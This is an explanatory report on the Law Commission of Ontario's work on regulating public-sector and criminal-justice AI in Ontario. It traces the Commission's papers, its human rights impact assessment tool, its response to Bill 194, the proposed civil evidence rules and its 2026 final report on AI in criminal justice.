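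Many governments and companies preferred voluntary "ethical AI" guidelines. They argued that detailed laws might discourage investment, that the technology was changing too fast, or that it was too early to legislate. Thomas and colleagues replied that such guidelines are vague and unenforceable. For instance, a guideline may state that AI should be lawful without specifying which laws apply. They still wanted guidelines to supplement legislation, because no single statute could deal with every use of AI.

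Thomas and colleagues thought the American bail tools proved that guidelines are not enough. The example shows what can go wrong when governments adopt a technology before regulating it, but it is weaker evidence that legislation would have worked. The statutory model they most admired, Washington State's House Bill 1655, was still a proposal, and the federal Directive had been fully in effect for only a year. The case for legislation therefore depended more on legal principle than on results. A statute can create enforceable duties, and a government can't change it without going back to the legislature.

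The main elements they wanted in a complete system of regulation were:

- basic duties for every government system, whatever its risk;
- public registers of AI systems, and disclosure of the data and processes behind them;
- mandatory, published impact assessments;
- express compliance with the Charter and human rights law;
- standards for data;
- regular audits and independent oversight;
- meaningful remedies for people whom a system harms.

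The paper did not resolve the difficulties raised by two of these. Many officials feared that disclosing too much, especially source code, would help people manipulate a system. The LCO acknowledged this concern but favoured broad disclosure of data. It also supported independent oversight but did not decide whether a new body or an existing one, such as a privacy or human rights commission, should provide it.

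*Regulating AI* doesn't cover the private sector. It also leaves out specialised rules such as those on evidence and criminal procedure, though it says any use of AI in criminal courts should come with reforms to both.

### Ontario's promises, DNA software and Europe

In May 2021 Ontario began consulting the public on a Trustworthy AI Framework, its planned policy for its own use of AI. It promised no AI in secret, AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), a submission sent that June, praised these promises and set out ten commitments and first steps to make them effective.

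The most demanding proposal was that Ontario should not buy or use any high-risk AI until the framework was in place. To define "high-risk", the LCO borrowed a list from the European Commission's newly proposed AI law and added tools for child welfare, benefits, housing, fraud detection and decisions by courts or tribunals. Silver and Christian had asked whether courts should ever use bail tools. The ban partly answers them, since it would have stopped the province from using those tools, but only until Ontario had its framework.

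Also in June 2021, the LCO published its case study of probabilistic genotyping. This software interprets DNA samples too faint or mixed for ordinary methods and calculates how strongly they point to a particular person. Canadian courts were already dealing with its results, so the study addressed one of the questions about evidence that *Regulating AI* had set aside. In November, the LCO released *Comparing European and Canadian AI Regulation*, which it says it wrote with a University of Ottawa research chair on accountable AI.

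Ontario meanwhile continued to develop its framework, announcing an action plan in September 2021 and publishing draft principles for the ethical use of AI in January 2022. The LCO welcomed them but thought their legal status and enforceability were still unclear.

### *Accountable AI*, June 2022

*Accountable AI* completed the move to civil and administrative justice. It deals with decisions in areas such as social benefits, child protection and immigration. The Law Commission of Ontario used Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Netherlands' SyRI as warnings. These systems searched large amounts of government data for irregularities in benefit or employment insurance records. All three caused great harm and faced legal challenges, and their governments eventually reformed or cancelled them.

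The first nine of its 19 recommendations concern the Trustworthy AI Framework. They repeat the call to hold back high-risk systems and to put the framework into legislation, and extend it to municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals. In 2021 the LCO wanted criminal justice tools inside the general framework, but it now recommended a separate framework for them. The next two recommendations largely restate the regulatory system from *Regulating AI* and add a requirement to measure and correct bias.

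On human rights, the LCO proposed a provincial strategy that would include an impact assessment designed for Ontario and guidance on which uses of AI to prohibit. On administrative law, it wanted an Ontario version of the federal Directive that would settle the questions about disclosure and reasons that Thomas had raised in 2019. It could also explain how to judge whether a decision influenced by AI was reasonable.

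The last five recommendations cover civil procedure, evidence, training, monitoring and the government's liability. Legal IT Insider's *Law Commission of Ontario AI report demands government accountability* singled out the recommendation on liability. A 2019 Ontario statute had raised doubts about whether people could sue the province for negligence over its AI systems, and the LCO said the government should not use the statute to block such claims.

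The LCO decided not to recommend a "right to contest AI", a separate legal right to challenge any decision that AI makes or influences. It said too many legal, technical and operational questions remained, and that reforms to regulation, human rights and administrative law were more urgent, but it favoured further study. Ontarians would still have existing routes, such as an appeal, a human rights claim or a lawsuit, and the LCO chose to improve those first. This order is reasonable, because a new right would be of little use to someone who didn't know that software was involved or couldn't find out how it worked.

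Here the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) explicitly linked regulation to individual cases. A family that loses its housing benefit needs regulation to find out that a scoring program exists and how the ministry tested it. The ministry has less reason to follow the rules if no family can take it to a tribunal and win. The LCO also warned that only the richest and most sophisticated litigants might be able to bring these cases. Yet none of its 19 recommendations would pay for a claimant's lawyer or expert. The closest is a proposal for government, legal clinics, judges and technologists to consider together how to make challenges fair and affordable.

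## What has the project done since 2022 on human rights and criminal justice?

After *Accountable AI*, the LCO divided its AI work into two projects. Susie Lindsay leads AI Regulation and Human Rights, which continues the work on civil and administrative justice, and Ryan Fritsch leads AI in Criminal Justice. Lindsay's project has produced a questionnaire for finding discrimination in AI systems, and advice on a provincial bill and court rules. Fritsch's project produced five papers in 2025 and a final report in October 2026. The projects overlap, because the LCO's most serious objection to the bill was that it left out the police and the courts.

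### A questionnaire about discrimination

*Accountable AI* had proposed a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) designed for Ontario. The LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) launched one on 6 November 2024 (OHRC, *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies*, 2024). The Canadian Human Rights Commission contributed to it.

Lindsay and Thomas (2025) wrote in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* that the LCO thought the HRIA was necessary because many Canadian organisations were writing rules for their own AI that covered privacy, security and copyright but often left out human rights or drew on foreign law. The LCO also found in its consultations that few people understood Canadian human rights law. The HRIA also covers the private sector, which *Regulating AI* had left out, because Ontario's Human Rights Code binds private landlords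 and employers as well as ministries.

The *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), by the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, has two parts. Part A contains 26 questions and ends by placing the system in one of six categories, from "not high risk" to unjustified differential treatment. Part B contains 33 questions about reducing the risks. An organisation should go through them when it first develops the idea, before outsiders get access to the system, within 90 days of any material change, and once a year.

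In the earlier example, a ministry scores housing benefit claims for fraud and adds ten points if the claimant changed address twice in a year. In answering questions 1 to 4, the ministry writes down what the program does, what it is for, who might gain or lose, and why other methods, such as random checks, wouldn't be good enough.

Questions 5 to 9 are about how the ministry uses the program. The program produces a score that influences a decision (question 5), and the decision concerns a government service (question 6). Those two answers are enough to make the program high risk. The other three questions cover biometrics, tracking behaviour, and influencing or predicting people's behaviour on a large scale. Questions 10 to 13 are about the people affected. Many housing benefit claimants have disabilities or are single parents, so the program would count as high risk on this basis too.

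Questions 14 to 17 cover the program's results. Suppose a test shows that the program flags 12% of claims from recent immigrants and 4% of other claims, mainly because newcomers change address more often. Address changes are then a proxy for place of origin, a ground of discrimination the Code forbids. Questions 18 and 19 are for a ministry that can't run this test because it doesn't record where claimants come from. It should consider collecting that data and taking the same precautions it would if the program did treat groups differently.

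Questions 20 to 22 help the ministry judge whether the difference is lawful. The program doesn't exist to help a disadvantaged group (question 20). Being flagged harms people, because an investigation can delay their rent money (question 21). The ministry has no justifiable reason for the difference (question 22), since it could drop the address rule without undue hardship. The last four questions cover accessibility and the interests of children.

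The program clearly belongs in the worst category, for which the advice is to consider limiting or abandoning the system. But read literally, the instructions put it in the category for lawful exceptions. The worst category requires a "no" to all of questions 20, 21 and 22, and the ministry answered "yes" to question 21 because the program hurts people. A single "yes" is enough to make a system a lawful exception. A note under question 22 has a similar fault, since it treats the lack of a justifiable reason as a sign that the system probably doesn't discriminate. These are evidently drafting mistakes. A human rights lawyer would notice them, but Lindsay and Thomas also hoped to help people with no training in the subject.

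In Part B, the ministry would set up regular reviews and decide who has the authority to fix problems (questions 1 to 6). It would then consider what to tell claimants and the public, check its data, and work out how to explain a score (7 to 20). The remaining questions cover consultation (21 to 26) and testing (27 to 33). For one of these, the ministry would have to name its measure of fairness and defend the choice. How to measure fairness is also the central problem in the COMPAS dispute. The HRIA doesn't prescribe a measure, and it warns that statistical tests can't replace a legal analysis of discrimination.

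### What an impact assessment can't do

Lindsay and Thomas acknowledged several limits of these assessments. Nobody has to act on the document an assessment produces. No single set of questions can deal properly with credit scores, hiring and policing. An organisation can fill in the form in bad faith to justify a decision it has already made. An AI system can also change after it is assessed, which leaves the assessment out of date.

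The HRIA also covers only discrimination, so it doesn't address the possibility that a facial recognition system could treat every group alike and still be used for mass surveillance. Some companies wanted a certificate for completing the assessment that they could publicise or use in their defence if someone challenged their system. The LCO refused, because a form completed in advance shouldn't excuse discrimination that happens later.

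The people the LCO consulted disagreed about whether the HRIA should be compulsory. Many thought that organisations would otherwise use it for "ethics washing", while others feared that detailed requirements would deter innovation. Lindsay and Thomas proposed a compromise in which a statute would require a human rights assessment and more flexible standards would set out its contents. Public bodies would have to publish at least a summary, and high-risk systems would need outside review.

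Some people consulted pointed out that companies have a reason not to look for risks if they must disclose the ones they find. Lindsay and Thomas accepted that private companies should have lighter disclosure duties, perhaps depending on the level of risk.

For now the HRIA is voluntary, and organisations assess themselves. The Backgrounder describes extensive consultation but no trial of the finished tool on a working system, so it isn't known whether the HRIA reduces discrimination in practice. The two commissions are revising the HRIA, and the Law Commission of Ontario describes the new version as forthcoming. The 2024 edition still appears to be the only one.

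### Bill 194 and the missing police

Ontario first tried to regulate public sector AI by statute in 2024, with Bill 194. The LCO had been calling for legislation since 2021, but it thought this bill was far too thin. Its three sections on AI filled a page and a half.

Thomas and Lindsay led the LCO's response. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), dated 11 June, mainly criticized the bill for falling short of the government's own principles. The government had promised people a way to challenge decisions made with AI in its Trustworthy AI Framework, and meaningful explanations and respect for human rights in its draft ethical principles. The bill provided for none of these, and it left most of the important choices to later regulations, which the government could make without legislative debate.

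The LCO also objected to the bill's definition of a "public sector entity". The definition covered children's aid societies, school boards and the institutions subject to two freedom of information statutes. On the LCO's reading, it left out police services, courts and tribunals. A police force could therefore adopt facial recognition or predictive policing without meeting any of the bill's requirements, while a school board might have to account for much less dangerous software.

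The LCO made eleven recommendations in June. On 15 November it sent a legislative committee a revised list of ten, seven of them with draft wording for the bill. In this second submission, the Law Commission of Ontario (2024) asked the province to:

- apply the law to police, courts and tribunals;
- list every public sector AI system in a public register, and notify people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them;
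- require an assessment of privacy, human rights and fair procedure before a public body uses a system;
- set risk categories, with duties such as independent audits;
- create an AI commissioner, chosen by an all-party panel and reporting to the legislature;
- review the law within two years.

*Regulating AI* had left open who should provide oversight, and the LCO later proposed a commissioner. The LCO also opposed exempting high-risk systems that public bodies already had.

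The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and its AI provisions became part of the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024. According to Lindsay and Thomas, the Act provides for accountability frameworks, disclosure, reporting, risk management and prohibitions for some public bodies. But contrary to two of the LCO's main points, it doesn't mention human rights, and it exempts AI in criminal justice, including policing, and in courts and tribunals.

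The Charter and the Human Rights Code still apply to the police despite the exemption, and Toronto's police board has had an AI policy since 2022. A provincial AI directive from December 2024 requires ministries to assess and control risks but doesn't expressly require an impact assessment.

The Act's effect on the bodies it does cover is harder to judge, because the bill applied the AI duties only to bodies and uses that regulations would specify, and it is unclear which of the Act's AI sections are in force. Federal law doesn't fill the gap, because a proposed AI statute lapsed when Parliament was prorogued.

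### AI evidence in civil courts

*Regulating AI* had also left out the rules of evidence. In October 2025, the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) publicised a submission on how Ontario's civil rules could improve access to justice in cases involving AI evidence. It had sent the submission to the AI subcommittee of the Civil Rules Committee, which works on the procedure for lawsuits.

A year later the committee had sent proposed rules to the attorney general, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. One rule covers evidence that a party admits came from AI. The judge could require that party to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that the results are valid and reliable. Bias that the Human Rights Code prohibits would be a priority. The other rule covers deepfakes and other undisclosed AI material, which courts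 would presume inadmissible.

Prompts were particularly difficult because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy and can also distort the answer. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gave the example of asking an AI system about an employee's productivity versus their lack of productivity. Under the proposal, a party could keep its prompts private, but the judge might then refuse the evidence.

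Lauwers said the subcommittee had "seriously amended" the rules after consulting the profession, and he expected revised text in November 2026. The LCO was one of those who commented, but there is no evidence that its submission led to any particular change. The rules would help someone suing a ministry in court over a fraud score, but they wouldn't govern criminal trials or benefit appeals before a tribunal.

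### Five papers and a long consultation

Fritsch's criminal justice project was under way by June 2024, when the LCO mentioned it in the first Bill 194 submission. But *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026), in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *CBA National*, dates the project to 2025. The LCO published the papers and opened the consultation that year, so the date fits the public part of the current project but leaves out the 2019 forum and the 2020 paper on bail.

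The five papers of April 2025 follow a Canadian case through the criminal justice system, much as the organisers of the 2019 forum had done. They begin with police use of AI and risk scores. Neubauer and Thompson's *AI at Trial and on Appeal* (2025) covers the later court stages, and McPhail, Pratt and Singh's *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) covers supervision of the system as a whole. In its announcement, which appears in the Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *AI in Criminal Justice Series by the Law Commission of Ontario*, the LCO acknowledged that AI had many benefits but warned of false arrests, mass surveillance and biased policing.

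The LCO accepted written submissions until 7 July 2025, and Fritsch hoped to have final recommendations by late 2025 or early 2026, according to Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI*. The LCO also held roundtables on AI evidence in Toronto and on police facial recognition in Vancouver. In December 2025, the LCO's report on the Toronto event, *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (2025), still gave early 2026 as the date for the final report, which came out that October.

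CBA National reported that more than 1,400 people were consulted. The Law Commission of Ontario says it found broad consensus on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards. That is plausible, but these points are very general. A police chief and a defence lawyer could both want clear standards but disagree about what they should allow.

The advisory committee's membership had also changed by October 2026. It included Tamir Israel and Shakir Rahim of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and Dina Zalkind of Legal Aid Ontario. Seven of the thirteen members worked for the police, the courts or the two justice ministries, down from nine in 2025. These changes partly answer the criticism that the committee consisted mostly of officials, though it still had no member from a group that specifically represents heavily policed communities.

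### The final report, October 2026

The Law Commission of Ontario's final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), came out on 22 October. Its 29 recommendations fall into six groups.

| Recommendations | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | A provincial framework for AI in criminal justice |
| 4–9 | Legislation |
| 10–15 | Risk categories and ways to reduce risks |
| 16–20 | A public register, standard risk assessments, procurement and oversight |
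| 21–24 | Rules for AI evidence |
| 25–29 | Access to justice and the capacity of institutions |

Many of these proposals would apply what the LCO had wanted in Bill 194 to the police and criminal courts. Ontario could amend the 2024 Act or pass a companion law, according to *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026). The law would include a precautionary principle (roughly, that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to delay safeguards) and set mandatory risk categories.

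Institutions would have to disclose their AI systems publicly, complete an impact assessment designed for criminal justice, and keep auditing the systems. The last two requirements address weaknesses Lindsay and Thomas had found in impact assessments: one form can't suit every use, and its answers go out of date.

The LCO also wants a dedicated body to supervise AI in criminal justice. Until one exists, the province's Inspector General of Policing and its Law Enforcement Complaints Agency would take on extra duties. Police services would report their use of AI to these two bodies, and the public would get an annual report.

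Evidence is more complicated because the federal and provincial governments share responsibility for criminal justice, so the LCO proposed a joint committee to study AI evidence and recommend basic safeguards. This makes constitutional sense but will take time. Ontario's civil rules have already reached the attorney general, so civil litigants may get specific protection from undisclosed AI evidence before criminal defendants do.

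The recommendations on legal aid partly fill the gap that *Accountable AI* left on paying for lawyers. The LCO now wants the attorney general's ministry to give Legal Aid Ontario more funding for defending cases with AI evidence. It also proposes an AI centre within Legal Aid Ontario to train lawyers, do research and support test cases. Legal Aid Ontario would gain from this, but accused people need the help because they can't make much use of disclosure about an algorithm without a lawyer who understands it. The proposal covers only criminal defence, so it wouldn't help a family that loses its housing benefit.

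In 2020, the LCO had hoped that Canada would legislate before adopting these technologies, but for some uses it is now too late. CBA National reported that Canadian prosecutors can use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot for legal memos and research, and that courts have used AI for transcripts, research and help with writing judgments. Police use AI more widely. *AI & Policing*, a research synthesis, found that police across Canada were using or exploring tools from facial recognition to AI-assisted reports, and that no AI-specific legislation governed them. Fritsch and Thomas also wrote in the final report's summary that no Canadian government had yet enacted such rules for police or criminal courts.

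Britain and the United States, which the LCO studied for the report, are further ahead in using the technology. CBA National noted that police in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. In 2026, more than 50 American cities cancelled their licences with Flock Safety, which supplies automated licence plate readers. The cancellations support the LCO's view that adopting a technology before settling the rules can damage public trust, though cities can also cancel contracts for other reasons.

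### Responses so far

There has been little published reaction to the report. The legal press covered it mostly in the LCO's own words, quoting only Fritsch and Thomas, from the summary. On 5 November Fritsch discussed the recommendations on Law Syrup's legal education podcast, in *AI in Criminal Justice (with Ryan Fritsch)* (2026). The Law Foundation, which funds the LCO, also supports the podcast. CBA National also interviewed Fritsch and looked at the work of Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University who studies AI in criminal justice.

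There is no known response to the final report from the Ontario government, a police force or a defence lawyers' association. Six weeks is a short time for a government to answer 29 recommendations, so the lack of a response doesn't show that the province has rejected them.
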